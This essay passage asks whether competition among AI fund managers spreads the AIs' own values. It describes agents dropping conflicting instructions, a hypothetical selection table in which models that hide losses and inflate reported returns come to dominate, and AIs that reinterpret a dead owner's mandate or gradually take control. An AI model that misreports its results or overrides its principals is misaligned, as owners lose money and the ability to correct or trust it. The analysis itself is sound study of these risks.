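Ana's AI might do nothing except carry out her goal. Its skill would then affect how fast her fortune grows, but its values would not, because it has none that change what it does. Her goal would pass the test, or her written mandate would if the AI kept following it after her death. The simulated investment funds come close to this case, since most newer models kept to their assigned goal for 30 quarters under pressure. Nobody has yet observed an AI doing this with a whole fortune over many years.

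An AI may also obey its owner but have leanings of its own, which matter wherever the owner's instructions leave something open. Suppose a cautious model manages half of all capital, which grows by 5% a year, and a bolder model manages the other half, which grows by 7%. After thirty years, the bolder model manages 64% of capital. If the owners' goals are unrelated to which model they use, the mix of goals hardly changes, and competition has favoured only a way of investing. If the owners choose again at random every five years, the split returns to about half each time. The AI's leanings pass both parts of the test only if owners stay with the same model or if its successors share those leanings.

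Researchers have observed the kinds of leanings this case starts from, including the preference for large companies and the tendency of some agents to drop instructions that conflicted with their trained values. They have not shown that such leanings made some owners richer than others over time, or that the leanings persisted through several generations of models.

Owners could also choose AI by results alone. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 models manage money. Five percent of them hide their losses and report average returns of 12%, while the rest report 8%. Luck makes reported returns vary in both groups, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Owners keep the tenth of models with the highest reported returns, copy each ten times and repeat. In the last column, they also inspect the winners before copying them and discard half of those that hide losses.

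| Rounds of copying | Share that hide losses, no inspection | Share with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 88% | 37% |

Inspectors would have to catch about three quarters of the cheats among the winners to keep cheats at 5%. No owner wanted this trait, and no AI had to plan its spread. Boudry and Friederich would be right to call this breeding, but the owners are selecting for something they can't see. If the hidden losses are real, the owners also end up with less money than they believe, and some will discover the shortfall when they try to spend it.

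But if the trait does produce faster growth, for example because the AI breaks promises that its owner would have kept, owners who don't care how their AI behaves would outgrow those who do. Competition would then favour both the AI's disposition and the owners' indifference to it.

People choose AI partly by results, as the programming tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine show. They usually also consider factors such as price, reputation and safety. No known case has gone as far as the one in the table, where owners copy only the best performers until a trait they would have rejected becomes the norm.

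An AI would displace its owner most completely if it outlived or controlled him. An AI that faithfully follows a dead owner's instructions only continues to pursue his goal. If it reinterprets the instructions to suit its own values, and nobody can replace it, those values determine how the money grows and what it eventually buys. The AI would then be the principal in practice, although someone else might still be the principal in law.

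Such an AI need not have fought for its position. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, points out that people already protect AI from attack, improve it and supply it with chips and energy, because this serves their own purposes. Theorists had feared that AI would do these things for itself. Estep expects control to move gradually to AI as a result. He is also sceptical of Hendrycks's explanation, because today's AI largely lacks the large populations, reproduction and deaths that usually drive natural selection.

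Estep sees an early sign of this shift in Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. But Anthropic can still reject the code or replace the model. No known AI has kept lasting control of a fortune against its owner's wishes, or kept using a dead owner's money to pursue its own values. If an owner does lose control, it may be hard to notice, because an owner who approves everything his AI suggests looks the same from outside whether or not he could still refuse.
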